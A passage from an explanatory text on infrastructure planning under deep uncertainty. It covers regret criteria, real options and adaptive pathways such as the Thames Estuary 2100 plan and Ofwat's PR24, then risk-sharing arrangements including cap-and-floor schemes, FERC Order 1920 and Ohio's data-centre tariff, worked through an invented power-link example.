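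The reason is that emitting about 500 billion tonnes too much carbon causes roughly four times as much regret on average as emitting 500 billion tonnes too little, and the largest regret is about 15 times as great. Regret is highest in models where warming has a lasting effect on economic growth. Zachary's warning about extreme scenarios applies here, because someone who rejected those models would probably arrive at a less urgent policy.

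Rennels and colleagues checked whether the result depended on the worst case by choosing the policy with the lowest mean regret instead. It followed almost the same path until 2050, which they take as evidence that the finding doesn't depend much on the form of regret. But there is a puzzle in this, because with fixed probabilities

$$\sum_s p_s R_{as} = \sum_s p_s \max_b V_{bs} - \sum_s p_s V_{as}$$

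The first term on the right is the same for every option, so the option with the lowest mean regret also has the highest average result, as Anderson and Zachary point out. The mean-regret and equal-probability policies were 30 years apart, but they should have been identical if both calculations used the same options, weights and units. Rennels and colleagues chose the mean-regret policy from their 100 candidates but calculated the equal-probability policy separately. Part of the gap may therefore come from the list of candidates or from how they measured results, rather than from aversion to regret.

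### Should scenarios have probabilities?

Savage also made the strongest theoretical argument for using probabilities. In 1954 he showed that anyone whose choices satisfy certain reasonable conditions must act as if they had assigned probabilities to the possible futures and were maximising an average. By this argument, a planner who refuses to state probabilities either uses them implicitly or will sometimes choose inconsistently, as when the giant link changed the ranking of the other options.

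Zachary calculated the probabilities implied by Britain's decision to buy 47.8 GW of capacity. If only the two scenarios that determined the amount could occur, the purchase would make sense for someone who gave the low-demand scenario a 68% chance and the cold one a 32% chance. Officials could be asked whether they believed those probabilities, even if they would never have published them.

Defenders of minimax regret can reply that some of the theorem's conditions are not compelling for infrastructure. Savage's proof requires infinitely many scenarios, and many later versions require planners to have preferences between lotteries, such as a coin toss between the large link and the small one. Other theorists have found different conditions that lead to minimax regret. Those conditions allow the ranking of two options to depend on which others are available, which is what critics object to,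 so the mathematics doesn't settle the dispute.

Using probabilities also raises practical problems. The scenarios seldom cover every possible future, as Dent and colleagues pointed out to Ofgem. A decision can also change the probabilities. Cheap electricity from the link might help to keep the smelter open, for example, so no single set of probabilities would be right for all four options. Finally, a published percentage can look more certain than the panel was.

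These are good reasons not to rely on one set of probabilities, but they don't justify ignoring likelihood altogether. Anderson and Zachary suggest a compromise in which the parties state only what they can agree on, such as that one scenario is at least as likely as another. The planner then finds each option's lowest average over all the probabilities that fit those statements, and chooses the option for which it is highest:

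$$\max_a \min_{p \in P} \sum_s p_s V_{as}$$

Here $P$ is the set of acceptable probabilities. If the parties agree on nothing about the probabilities, this is the worst-case criterion, and the backers build no link. If they agree only that no scenario is more likely than steady growth, the lowest possible average is £30m for the small link, £7m for the expandable link and −£74m for the large one. That single point of agreement is enough to make the small link preferable to building nothing.

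Dent and colleagues propose letting decision makers try different weights themselves to see when the preferred option changes. They add that the weights needn't be strict probabilities. A minister might give extra weight to an unlikely disaster to show that the government had taken it seriously.

The link's backers could vary the weight on early closure while keeping the weights on the other three scenarios in the ratio 5:3:1, as in the weighted average above.

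| Weight on early closure | Option with the highest average |
|---|---|
| Below 21% | Large link |
| 21% to 65% | Expandable link |
| 65% to 70% | Small link |
| Above 70% | No link |

Someone who rejects every link because of the worst case is therefore acting as if the chance of early closure were more than 70%, a figure few people who know the smelter would defend. The backers don't need to settle whether the chance is 30% or 50%, because the expandable link has the highest average in both cases. If some of them think it is 10% and others 30%, they do need to resolve that difference.

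The other weights matter too. Writing $p_G$, $p_B$, $p_C$ and $p_L$ for the weights on steady growth, the boom, early closure and local generation, the large link has a higher average than the expandable one only if

$$31p_G + 120p_B > 172p_C + 100p_L$$

Each number is the difference between the two links' NPVs in that scenario. Most of the large link's advantage comes from the boom scenario, so its backers should be ready to explain why they expect a boom.

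## Designing the investment so that it can change

The robustness criteria treated each design as a choice that the backers make today and never revisit. But the backers could also build the link in steps. Starting from nothing, they could build the small link, pay extra to leave room for expansion, and pay extra again to have full capacity from the start. The table splits the large link's invented NPVs into these steps, in millions of pounds. Each row shows how much that step adds to the rows above it, and the average weights the four scenarios equally.

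| Step | Steady growth | Industrial boom | Early closure | Local generation | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Build the small link | 120 | 200 | −60 | 40 | 75 |
| Leave room to expand | 10 | 280 | −50 | −40 | 50 |
| Build full capacity at once | 31 | 120 | −172 | −100 | −30.25 |

The small link pays for itself in three of the four scenarios, so it is roughly a low-regret investment, one that is worthwhile in nearly all scenarios. Room to expand is worth a great deal in a boom and costs £40m to £50m in the two scenarios where the backers don't need it. Building full capacity from the start loses money on average, so the backers should wait to add it.

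The engineers then have to work out which physical parts belong to each step. Room to expand might mean a larger site at each end, a wider trench and planning permission for a second cable. These cost much less than the cable itself, but the backers might be unable to get them later if there are houses around the site by then. The second cable can wait because factories will still make cables in ten years.

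### Real options and the value of waiting

A real option is the right, but not the obligation, to take a later step with a physical investment, such as expanding, postponing or abandoning it. The name comes from finance, where an option lets its holder buy a share later at a fixed price. The link's spare room is a real option to expand. Most of its value comes from being able to expand only if there is a boom, and an appraisal would miss this if it assumed that the backers would expand in every scenario or in none.

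The backers also have the option to wait and see which scenario they are in. If waiting cost nothing, it could never give a worse expected result than deciding now. With probabilities $p_s$ and NPVs $V_{as}$ as before,

$$\sum_s p_s \max_a V_{as} \;\ge\; \max_a \sum_s p_s V_{as}$$

The left side is the average result for someone who learns the scenario and then picks the best option for it. The right side is the best average result for someone who must pick one option for all the scenarios. Whatever the probabilities, the left side can't be smaller, because someone who learns the scenario can still pick the option they would have picked without knowing it. The two sides are equal only if one option is best, or tied for best, in every scenario that could occur, because learning the scenario then doesn't improve the result.

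With equal weights, the best choice now is the expandable link, which averages £125m. Backers who knew the scenario would pick the best option for it, including no link at all if the smelter were going to close early. Their average would be

$$\frac{161 + 600 + 0 + 40}{4} = 200.25$$

Perfect information is therefore worth at most £75.25m, before the costs of delay. This is also the expandable link's average regret.

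Real information is rarely perfect. The same method gives the value of learning the answer to just one question before choosing:

| What the backers learn first | Average NPV | Value of learning it |
|---|---|---|
| Whether growth will be steady | £132.75m | £7.75m |
| Whether local generation will expand | £135m | £10m |
| Whether the smelter will close early | £165.25m | £40.25m |
| Whether there will be a boom | £175m | £50m |
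| Which of the four scenarios will occur | £200.25m | £75.25m |

The backers have worried most about the smelter, but knowing whether a boom is coming would be worth slightly more. They should build the large link if it is; otherwise the small one has the highest average. Research on the first two questions would hardly be worth paying for.

Waiting usually has a cost, however. Suppose that a delay moved all the link's costs and benefits back by the same number of years. If the backers knew the scenario for certain after five years, the average of £200.25m would be worth £169m today, still well above the £125m from building the expandable link now. But an early closure might not become certain until it happened, after year 15. If the backers waited until then, the £200.25m would be worth only £120m today, so they would do better to build the expandable link now.

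Even this understates the cost of delay, because the regions lose the savings they would have made in the meantime. Under steady growth, delaying the large link by a year costs about £5m if all 40 years of benefits still follow, starting a year late. If the benefits still end on the original date, perhaps because the regions will no longer need the link after that, the delay costs about £16m. Planning permission may also expire, and old power stations have to keep running until the link opens.

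Official advice has sometimes favoured waiting without offering a way to weigh these costs. New Zealand's transport appraisal manual recommended investigating uncertainties further and putting a project on hold until better information arrived. *Climate change adaptation and investment decision making* (Torshizian, Isack and Fehling, 2022), a review for the country's transport agency, found that the manual offered no clear way to capture uncertainty. The review recommended plans that begin before the main uncertainties are resolved and then adapt, and it recommended assessing them with scenario analysis and real options analysis.

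### Signposts, triggers and lead times

An adaptive pathway sets out such a plan in advance. Planners choose signposts, which are the measurements they will watch, and triggers, which are the values at which they will act. They also need to know each step's lead time, the years between deciding on it and being able to use it.

The trigger has to come before the limit, by enough to cover the lead time. If a link can carry at most $x_{\max}$, its peak load grows by $g$ a year and a second cable takes $L$ years, the backers must order the cable when the load reaches

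$$x_{\text{trigger}} = x_{\max} - gL$$

Suppose the cable takes five years and the load grows by 4% of capacity a year. The trigger is then 80% of capacity, but in a boom, with the load growing by 8% of capacity a year, it would be 60%. If the backers kept the 80% trigger in a boom, the link would be full for two and a half years before the new cable arrived. Using 60% in every future, however, might lead them to order a cable just before demand levelled off. They can reduce both risks by watching the rate of growth as well as the load, or by getting permission early, which shortens the lead time.

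Pathways also have to avoid lock-in, where an early step makes a later one impossible or very expensive. A trench with room for only one cable would cause lock-in for the link, as would a long contract that promised all the link's capacity to one customer.

### The Thames Estuary 2100 plan

London's tidal flood defences are a well-known example of an adaptive pathway. After a disastrous flood in 1953, Britain built the Thames Barrier, a row of steel gates across the river at Woolwich, and improved the surrounding defences. *Adapting flood risk management for an uncertain future* reports that this work took 30 years to plan and build. The gates close against storm tides, so the walls upstream only have to hold back ordinary high tides, while those downstream must hold back both.

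The Environment Agency, the public body that runs the barrier, published a plan for the rest of the century in 2012. The plan assumed a sea level rise of 90 cm by 2100 but could adapt to as much as 2.7 m, according to the agency's *Thames Estuary 2100* (2021), a summary of the plan's first review. The planners didn't choose a replacement for the barrier. All the pathways began with the same work on existing defences and divided only from about 2070. The agency had said in *The Thames Estuary 2100 Environmental Report Summary* (2009) that it was too early to make a definitive choice about work 60 years away, though it named two front-runners. Improving the existing defences was better for the environment, and a new barrier at Long Reach, further downstream, did best in the economic appraisal.

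*An adaptation pathway in action* (2021), a fact sheet on the plan, lists four kinds of option:

- improve the existing barrier;
- improve it and also store floodwater on land beside the estuary;
- build a new barrier;
- build a barrier with locks, so that boats can pass while the gates are shut.

The Environment Agency's *Managing future flood risk and Thames Barrier* now lists seven options, because a new barrier could stand at either of two sites, with or without locks, and engineers could also add locks to the existing barrier.

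The triggers for raising the walls differ on each side of the barrier. Downstream, the defences need to be 0.3 m or 0.6 m higher, depending on the place, when the storm tide with a 0.1% chance of occurring in any year passes 5.24 m above the national reference level at Southend. Upstream, the limit is an average of 50 barrier closures a year, because more would leave too little time for maintenance. Higher walls upstream let the operators leave the gates open for higher tides, which reduces closures.

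When projections change, the Agency changes the dates of these steps but not the heights, so a landowner rebuilding a river wall can know how high to make it even if the deadline later moves.

The Agency checks ten indicators every five years, including sea level, the condition of the defences and the number of people at risk. The first review, in 2016, found that the sea had risen by about 4.5 mm a year between 1999 and 2014, slightly faster than the plan assumed, and left the timetable alone. After the ten-year review, the Agency changed several dates, which the Environment Agency's *Major updates to Thames Estuary 2100 from 2012 to 2023* and its other guidance set out:

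| Step | Deadline in the 2012 plan | Deadline since 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| First raising of downstream defences | 2040 | 2040 |
| First raising of upstream defences | 2065 | 2050 |
| Choice of a barrier option | 2050 | 2040 |
| Chosen barrier option in operation | 2070 | 2070 |
| Second raising of upstream defences | 2100 | 2090 |

The upstream deadline moved by 15 years even though the Environment Agency's ten-year monitoring review had found no statistically significant increase in closures. The number of closures varies so much from year to year that it is a noisy signpost. It reached 50 in the stormy winter of 2013–14, but exceeded ten in only two other years up to 2020. The Agency told Carbon Brief that the limit was an average over time, so one bad winter didn't count as a breach.

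The new date came from a Monte Carlo model, described in Brand and Haigh's *Thames Barrier future closure numbers tool*, that projects closures from sea level rise, tidal cycles, storm surges and the accuracy of tide forecasts. The deadline moved partly because of new climate data and partly because the model accounted for years when the tidal cycle peaks. The Agency was right not to wait for the closures themselves, since by then it would have had no time to raise the walls. An adaptive plan with long lead times therefore still depends on forecasting.

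The planners had also misjudged some lead times. The Agency now allows 10 to 15 years to plan the downstream work instead of five, and it brought the barrier decision forward by ten years to leave time for planning and approval. It also no longer favours the two front-runners, because an economic review found that the costs and benefits of the options were much closer than before. If it had committed to Long Reach in 2012, it would have relied on a ranking that has since changed.

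To keep its options open until it chooses, the Agency needs rights to land for all of them, in an estuary where land is in great demand. It has marked out areas of interest of 4 km² at Long Reach and 7 km² at Gravesend. It also expects to need a barrier with locks by 2120 whichever option it chooses, so the next barrier must not rule out the one after it. The Environment Agency's *Funding Thames Estuary 2100* estimates that the whole plan will cost £16.2bn from 2023 to 2100, about 50% more than the 2012 estimate, partly because of inflation and because defences deteriorated faster than expected.

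In August 2026 the timetable came into question again. The Greenwich Wire (2026), citing the *Financial Times*, reported that officials had told ministers the barrier might need replacing between 2050 and 2060. They expected closures to reach 50 a year by 2035. A new barrier would cost at least £20bn, more than the Agency's published figure for the entire plan, and could take 30 years to build. At that pace, a decision in 2040 would just meet the old deadline of 2070. To have a barrier by 2060, the government would have to decide by 2030, and to have one by 2050 it should have decided in 2020. The Agency responded that it was actively assessing options, including upgrading or replacing the barrier. Monitoring has given decades of warning, but that may not be enough if a replacement takes 30 years to build.

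### Ofwat's core and alternative pathways

Ofwat made water companies plan in this way for its 2024 price review. Ofwat's *PR24 Final Methodology submission table guidance* (2023) asks companies to divide their planned improvements for 2025 to 2050 between a core pathway and alternative pathways. An activity belongs in the core pathway if it meets any of three conditions:

- companies would need it across a wide range of plausible futures;
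- it keeps future options open;
- it meets a short-term requirement.

Alternative pathways include investments that a company should make only in certain circumstances, such as a more adverse climate. The first two conditions match the first two steps of the power link. The third condition has little to do with uncertainty, because a company must meet a 2027 legal deadline even if the equipment it installs may be of little use by 2040.

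For each alternative pathway, the company must state how its costs differ from the core and how likely it is to be needed by 2050. It must also give the latest year for deciding whether to follow the pathway (the decision year) and the year the switch would happen (the trigger year). If an alternative pathway needs money before 2030, the company has to explain why that spending isn't in the core. Ofwat provides space for nine alternatives but doesn't expect one for each of its eight reference scenarios, since the same package may work in several.

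Companies give the most likely trigger year for drinking water but the earliest for wastewater, a small inconsistency. The earliest year is safer to plan for, because a company that plans for the most likely year will be late if events move faster.

The water company in the earlier example had 20 million litres a day to spare and would run short only if severe climate change and high demand came together. Suppose the shortage could happen by 2045, and that a reservoir costing £300m takes two years to design and ten to build. The decision year would be 2033, and construction would start in 2035. The company might put £10m for land and surveys in the core pathway, because this keeps the reservoir possible, and leave the £300m in an alternative pathway. The trigger for switching to that pathway could be a fall in spare water to 12 million litres a day by 2033. These figures are invented, but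 they show how much a company has to settle before its plan is adaptive.

Thames Water's *Our Long Term Delivery Strategy* (2023) shows how complicated this becomes for a company with over 10 million water customers. It has a core pathway, a "best value" pathway and separate alternatives for work such as replacing lead pipes, renewing large water mains and reducing sewage spills. In the plan for reliable water supplies, reaching a trigger point starts a review of whether to leave the best value pathway, but doesn't automatically release money. The company combines the separate pathways into totals for water and wastewater. Separate triggers let it change its plans for lead pipes without reopening those for sewage, but they also give it many more signposts to watch.

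South East Water has a core plan, a best value plan and five adaptive pathways. It also tested a scenario of its own, in which measures to save water and protect its sources take effect slowly because other organisations are late to respond. This addition is sensible because delays by others, as well as the weather, can cause a trigger to fail.

### Objections to flexible designs

A real option's value is an average over possible futures, so calculating it requires probabilities, which deep uncertainty makes hard to defend. The £50m value of room to expand, for example, depends on giving the four scenarios equal weight. As with early closure, the backers can instead look for the weights at which the decision changes. If the other three scenarios share the remaining probability equally, the expandable link has the highest average when the chance of a boom is between about 9% and 40%. The small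 link is better below that range, and the large one is better above it. People who put the chance at 15% and 35% can therefore agree on the design. This doesn't help if one side thinks the chance is 5% and the other 50%.

A more serious problem is that planners may see a trigger too late, as may have happened on the Thames. Some events also give little warning. Peak load on the link might stay high until the week the smelter closed, and by then the expandable link's backers would already have spent their money. The option to expand wouldn't recover it, so that design still loses £110m under early closure. Better signposts can help a little. The backers could watch whether the smelter renews its supply contracts or invests in new furnaces, since both should change before its electricity demand does. But where warning is likely to be short, a trigger won't protect them, so they need a cheaper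 first step or a protective contract.

Low-regret lists can also become an excuse for delay. A ministry that wants to avoid spending can approve a few studies, describe everything expensive as adaptive and leave the decision to its successors. The best safeguard is to publish a decision year, name who will decide and state what each year of delay costs. Ofwat's tables require a decision year. The Thames plan also has dates, and its reviews have brought several of them forward, which is some evidence that monitoring doesn't always lead to postponement. But setting dates doesn't guarantee that the work will be done. The Agency is responsible for only 12% of the estuary's fixed flood defences, or 39% by length, so much of the timetable depends on other owners.

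Expanding later usually costs more than building large once. The link's backers would have to hire the cable ship twice and dig up the same ground again, and if a boom came, they would miss some of its benefits in the meantime. The expandable link still has the highest average when the scenarios are weighted equally, leaving aside who pays for the spare room if nobody ever uses it. But backers with strong evidence of a coming boom would do better to build the large link straight away.

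## Using scenario results to decide who carries which risk

If the backers build the expandable link and no boom comes, somebody has to pay for the unused capacity. Risk allocation means the rules and contracts that settle who gains or loses when the future differs from the plan. The backers can start from their table of NPVs by scenario, which gives the size of each gain or loss they have to share.

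### Reading the risks from the results

If steady growth is the plan, the risk in every other scenario is the difference between its NPV and the plan's NPV. The table gives these differences in millions of pounds.

| Design | Industrial boom | Early closure | Local generation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large link | +439 | −443 | −261 |
| Small link | +80 | −180 | −80 |
| Expandable link | +350 | −240 | −130 |

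If the smelter closes, the large link loses about two and a half times as much as the small one, so the parties can't sensibly divide the risks until they know the design. They can also use the scenarios to help work out whom to talk to. The smelter's owner decides when to close it, and the government decides how much to subsidise local generation, but nobody in either region controls the world demand for metals that would bring a boom.

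Sensitivity analysis covers the more ordinary risks, such as a 10% overrun on the large link, which costs £80m. Builders have records of similar projects, so one of them will probably accept that risk in a fixed-price contract, but none will quote a price for the risk that the smelter closes.

The table doesn't show who initially receives the benefits. We assume from here on that the investor buys electricity in the cheaper region and sells it in the more expensive one, and so earns the whole NPV unless a contract or regulator changes that. For simplicity, we also assume that everyone discounts at 3.5%.

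### The usual rule and where it fails

The standard advice is to give each risk to whoever can best control it or, failing that, to whoever can best bear it. Ofwat's *PR24 redeterminations*, a submission to Britain's competition authority, applies the first part of this advice to water companies. They carry the risks they are best placed to manage, such as running their plants badly, but not the risk that customers use less water.

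The rule works well for construction costs. A builder who pays for overruns will try harder to avoid them, and can average them over many projects. It works less well for the smelter. Its owner can invest in new furnaces or give early notice of closure, but can't control metal prices. If low prices bankrupt the owner, it can't pay for an idle cable.

If a million consumer households shared a loss of £80m, each would lose only £80. But their region has just lost a large employer, so many would have to pay when they could least afford it. Unlike shareholders, they also can't sell their share of the risk. Taxpayers nationwide would spread the loss more widely, but they would be subsidising a link that most of them never use.

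A market price would normally settle who can bear a risk most cheaply, but under deep uncertainty two investors can disagree about how likely the risk is and neither can prove the other wrong. Closure costs the expandable link £240m, so an investor who puts the chance of closure at 10% would want at least £24m to carry that risk, while one who puts it at 40% would want at least £96m.

Disagreement about how likely the smelter is to close can still be useful, because whoever thinks closure least likely should charge the least to take on that risk. That is often the smelter's owner, who also knows the most about it. If the owner insists that the smelter will stay open for decades but won't agree to pay anything if it closes, the backers have some reason to doubt the claim. But the owner might also refuse because a long commitment can make it harder to borrow.

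When nobody controls a risk and nobody can price it, the rule doesn't settle who should carry it, but the parties can still avoid the worst mistakes. Anyone with some influence over the outcome should carry enough of the loss to care about it, and nobody should carry more than they could pay in the scenario where it occurs. The rest will fall on consumers or taxpayers, and a public body should decide that openly at the start, because those people may otherwise find out only when the investor goes bankrupt.

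### Five arrangements

In merchant investment, the investor builds the link without any guarantee and earns only the price difference between the regions. The investor keeps the profit from a boom and bears the whole loss from a closure, so it has good reason to study both. But lenders may refuse to finance a project that could lose £110m or more. The investor may also build too small a link, because extra capacity narrows the price difference it earns on every unit.

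Under regulated returns, a regulator approves the spending and lets the company recover it from consumers over many years, with a return on the amount still outstanding. Ofwat protects investment once it has entered the company's asset base and adjusts its value for inflation. It wants investors to have a "fair bet", meaning that an efficient company has a reasonable prospect of earning the allowed return. That return shouldn't include a premium for demand risk that consumers already carry.

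Consumers then bear the cost of a stranded asset, one that loses its use or income before its cost has been recovered. If they repaid the large link's £800m in equal instalments over 40 years, like a mortgage, they would pay about £37m a year. When the smelter closed after year 15, they would still owe £617m. Repaying over 25 years would reduce this to £404m but raise the instalments to about £49m a year. With the £5m running cost, consumers would pay more each year than the £50m the link saves them.

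Under a cap and floor, consumers make up the difference if the investor's income falls below the floor and receive the excess if it rises above the cap.

In a take-or-pay contract, a customer pays for the capacity it has reserved whether or not it uses it. Suppose the smelter guarantees the large link's full income, net of running costs, for 25 years. If the smelter closes after year 15 but keeps paying, the investor loses £58m instead of £282m. A loss remains because the link needs about 28 years of full income to break even. The contract also relies on the smelter's owner having money after the closure, so the backers should ask for a deposit or a guarantee from a parent company.

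The fifth arrangement is a concession whose length adjusts to revenue. The economists Eduardo Engel, Ronald Fischer and Alexander Galetovic proposed it for toll roads, and Chile used it in 1998 to auction the road from Santiago to Valparaíso. Firms bid the total revenue they want, in present value, and the lowest bid wins. The concession ends in the first year $T$ in which the discounted revenue reaches the bid $B$:

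$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} \frac{\text{revenue}_t}{(1+r)^t} \ge B$$

If traffic is light, the firm keeps the road for longer. For the large link, with a bid of £800m after running costs, the concession would last about 28 years under steady growth and 35 years if traffic were 10% lower. In a boom it would last about 16 years, if the extra income arrived evenly. The public then gets the link free of debt.

This works if revenue is merely slow to arrive. It doesn't help if the smelter closes after year 15, because the link would then collect only £518m and never reach £800m, however long the concession lasted. The firm also has less reason to attract customers, since more traffic mainly ends the concession sooner.

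The table compares the investor's NPV from the large link under each arrangement, in millions of pounds. The regulated return and the concession bid each just cover the investor's costs. The cap is £200m and the floor is minus £30m.

| Arrangement | Steady growth | Industrial boom | Early closure | Who carries the rest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Merchant investment | 161 | 600 | −282 | Nobody |
| Regulated return | 0 | 0 | 0 | Consumers |
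| Cap and floor | 161 | 200 | −30 | Consumers |
| 25-year take-or-pay contract | 161 | 600 | −58 | The smelter's owner |
| Flexible concession | 0 | 0 | −282 | Consumers gain in good futures but share no losses |

No firm would bid £800m for the flexible concession, because it could lose heavily and never gain. It would add a premium to its bid for the risk of closure, and the parties would again be arguing about its probability. They could combine the concession with a floor, but then consumers would bear the loss.

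### When protection changes the design

So far the design has stayed the same while the contract changed. In practice the investor chooses the design after seeing the contract. With a floor $F$ of minus £30m and a cap $K$ of £200m, a link with NPV $V$ gives the investor

$$I = \min(\max(V, F), K)$$

and consumers get $V - I$. The table shows both shares for each design.

| Design | Investor: growth, boom, closure, local generation | Investor's average | Consumers' average | Total |
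|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small link | 120, 200, −30, 40 | 82.5 | −7.5 | 75 |
| Large link | 161, 200, −30, −30 | 75.25 | 19.5 | 94.75 |
| Expandable link | 130, 200, −30, 0 | 75 | 50 | 125 |

On equal weights, the investor's best choice without the scheme was the expandable link, at £125m. With the scheme it is the small link, at £82.5m, which is the worst design for consumers and for the investor and consumers combined. The scheme has removed the investor's reason to choose the more robust expandable link. Room to expand is worth £280m in a boom, but the investor would get none of it because the small link already reaches the cap. If local generation expanded instead, the investor would earn £40m less from the expandable link than from the small one.

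The cap and the floor distort the choice in opposite directions, as the investor's averages show:

| Scheme | Small link | Expandable link | Large link | Investor's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75 | 125 | 94.75 | Expandable |
| Floor only | 82.5 | 145 | 175.25 | Large |
| Cap only | 75 | 55 | −5.25 | Small |
| Floor and cap | 82.5 | 75 | 75.25 | Small |
| Floor, with the investor keeping 30% above the cap | 82.5 | 96 | 105.25 | Large |
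| Investor keeps 30% above the cap and bears 30% below the floor | 80.25 | 90 | 81.1 | Expandable |

If the only remedy is to let the investor keep part of the income above the cap, the large link becomes the most attractive, because the investor shares in the boom while consumers still pay for nearly all the losses. The expandable link comes first again if the investor also bears the same share of losses below the floor, as long as that share is above about 13%. However, this weakens the guarantee. The investor's worst loss on the expandable link rises from £30m to £54m, and lenders may care more about that than about the average.

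Consumers could also pay for the spare room directly. By choosing the expandable link over the small one, the investor loses £7.5m on average, while consumers gain £57.5m. A payment of £10m, available only for the expandable design, would leave both better off. Raising the cap to £240m for that design would be worth the same to the investor on average, and consumers would pay for it only in a boom, when they could afford to. If the higher cap applied to every design, the large link would come first by a narrow margin.

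The simplest remedy is for the regulator to compare the designs by total value and offer the scheme only for the one it prefers. The developer would then have to submit more than one design, which it may not want to do, and the regulator would have to judge engineering choices that the developer understands better.

All these figures depend on weighting the scenarios equally, and the comparison is a little unfair to the cap and floor. Without protection, the investor might not build the expandable link, whatever its average result. The case for a cap and floor is strongest when the link would otherwise not be built, but the regulator should still check which design the investor would build under the scheme.

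### Britain's cap and floor for electricity storage

Ofgem first used a cap and floor for interconnectors, the cables that link Britain's grid with those of other countries. The government then chose it for long-duration electricity storage, such as pumping water uphill into reservoirs. Ofgem's *Long Duration Electricity Storage (LDES) window 1 eligibility assessment outcome* (2025) explains that the floor helps operators manage high capital costs and long construction times, while the cap lowers costs for consumers.

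The real scheme limits revenue rather than lifetime NPV. According to Ofgem's *Financial Framework* (2025), the regulator calculates the revenue floor and cap from a project's approved costs, adding running costs, depreciation, tax and a rate of return. The protection normally lasts 25 years. In its consultation, Ofgem used benchmark returns of 4.47% a year above inflation for the floor and 7.31% for the cap. On £800m of approved costs, those returns would add £36m to the floor and £58m to the cap in the first year.

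The floor and cap rise with a project's cost. This avoids some of the bias towards small designs in the link's example, where every design has the same floor and cap. But it gives developers less reason to save money, so Ofgem counts only costs that it considers economic and efficient.

Operators must also meet a minimum availability target to receive floor payments. The scheme therefore protects them from low electricity prices, which they can't control, but leaves them with some of the risk of breakdowns, which they can partly control. This is a sensible use of the usual rule that risks should go to those best able to control them.

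Ofgem first proposed that projects keep 10% of their revenue above the cap. Developers objected that this was too little, and many pointed to an Australian scheme with a 50% share. Ofgem then raised the share to 30%. Ofgem allows a higher floor only in exceptional cases, where a developer can show that lenders would otherwise refuse to finance the project, that no other option in the scheme would work and that consumers would benefit. The link's example suggests also asking whether the developer would choose a different design under the higher floor.

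Developers may propose a longer period of protection for assets that last well beyond 25 years. This can lower the yearly floor, but it also extends the guarantee into the years planners know least about. Ofgem warns that inflation-linked payments become more expensive in later years and may be unfair to future consumers.

Ofgem published its final choice of projects on 4 December 2026. *Long duration electricity storage window 1* lists 16 projects with a total capacity of 7,645 MW, subject to conditions. This is close to the top of the 2.7 to 7.7 GW range that Ofgem was seeking, according to Anstey's *Caps and Flaws*. Most of the 84 responses to the consultation disagreed with the selection and the limit on capacity, but Ofgem changed neither.

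The size of the programme matters because the 16 projects will sell into the same market. Storage earns money by buying electricity when it is cheap and selling it when it is expensive, and each new project narrows that price gap for the others. If the gap stayed small for years, many projects might need floor payments at the same time, and consumers couldn't count on gains from some to offset losses from others. Testing one project at a time wouldn't show this, so the regulator needs scenarios for the whole group.

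### Sharing the cost of American power lines

In the United States the dispute is mostly between groups of consumers. A long power line can benefit several states, and each would prefer the others to pay for it. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which regulates electricity transmission between states, addressed this in Order 1920 of May 2024. *Building for the Future Through Electric Regional Transmission Planning and Cost Allocation* (2024) amended the order that November.

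FERC's Order 1920 requires transmission planners to look 20 years ahead at least every five years and develop at least three plausible and diverse scenarios. They must also run at least one sensitivity test in each scenario, for example on extreme weather (RMI, *Understanding FERC's Order 1920*, 2024). Combining the two methods works well because a line that copes with a cold winter today may not cope with one after demand has doubled.

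Planners then estimate seven kinds of benefit for each line or group of lines. FERC lets them choose a line by its average benefit across scenarios, weighted by the probability of each. They may also use what FERC calls a "least-regrets" approach, which selects lines that are worthwhile in more than one scenario, even if another line does better in a single one. This approach is looser than minimax regret. FERC bars planners from rejecting a line just because it fails in one scenario and from requiring benefits of more than 1.25 times the cost, but it doesn't require them to select any line.

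If they do select one, its costs must be at least "roughly commensurate" with the benefits that each group of customers is expected to receive. The difficulty is that the benefits differ between scenarios. Suppose a line costs $900m and two states would receive these invented benefits, in millions of dollars:

| Scenario | State A | State B | Benefits divided by cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factories move to State A | 1,200 | 300 | 1.67 |
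| Even growth | 600 | 600 | 1.33 |
| Factories move to State B | 0 | 900 | 1.00 |
| Average | 600 | 600 | 1.33 |

An equal split matches the average benefits, so each state pays $450m. If the factories move to State B, State A pays $450m and gets no benefit. State A's regulator can see this in the table beforehand and may well reject the split. The states could instead agree to adjust the split every few years, but each time they would have to agree on how much the line had benefited each of them.

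FERC allows such bargains. Every region must have a default method for sharing costs, but states can negotiate that method first. FERC's *Order 1920* page also describes a State Agreement Process, which lets states agree on a different split for particular lines up to six months after planners select them.

The negotiations have been slow in PJM, the grid operator for 13 eastern and midwestern states and Washington, DC. Its existing rule for large regional lines, which FERC (2026) applied in a May 2026 order, charges half the cost by each area's share of demand and half by its modelled use of the line. In April 2026, the PJM Transmission Owners' *Notice of PJM TOs Consultation with MC* (2026) proposed charging half the cost of core long-term projects by share of demand. The states' committee, PARSEC (2026), wanted each state to be able to refuse to pay for anything beyond long-term reliability.

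Such an opt-out protects a state from paying for its neighbours' energy policies. But a line built for one purpose usually serves other purposes too, so a state that opts out may still get cheaper power from a line its neighbours paid for. If several states expect this, a line that would benefit all of them may never be built.

By August 2026 the two sides were in mediation and still had no agreement. PJM's *Unopposed Joint Motion for Extension of Time* (2026) asked FERC for a fourth extension, until 10 September. The parties called the talks productive.

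The order is also in doubt. Harvard EELP's *Regional Transmission Planning Rule* reports that a federal appeals court heard challenges to the order on 15 September 2026. Some challengers want the court to strike it down or narrow it, and others think it doesn't go far enough. The court had not ruled by early November, and most regions' compliance plans were still waiting for FERC's approval.

People are more likely to dispute benefit estimates when those estimates determine who pays. ACEG's *FERC Docket Tracker* describes a complaint by the utility regulators of five states against MISO, another grid operator, over a package of long-distance lines. The regulators argue that MISO overstated the benefits and therefore divided the costs unfairly. FERC lets planners discount future benefits to their present value, but forbids them to reduce the estimates further to account for uncertainty in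 the 20-year outlook. This rule limits arguments about how to adjust for uncertainty, but people can still dispute the scenarios and their weights.

### Making data centres pay for reserved capacity

Data centres pose the reverse of the smelter's problem, because network companies have to build lines for very large customers who may never arrive or may use much less electricity than they asked for. If that happens, other consumers pay for the unused capacity.

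In July 2025 Ohio's utility regulator approved a tariff for the network company AEP Ohio that works much like a take-or-pay contract. New data centres above 25 MW must pay for at least 85% of the demand they signed up for. A data centre that reserved 100 MW and used 40 MW would pay for 85 MW. The obligation lasts up to 12 years, including four years in which the data centre builds up its demand. Customers must also show that they can afford the payments, and they owe an exit fee if they cancel.

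The tariff assigns the risk to the data centre's owner, who can judge its own plans better than the network company can. It also discourages developers from reserving capacity in several places when they intend to build in only one.

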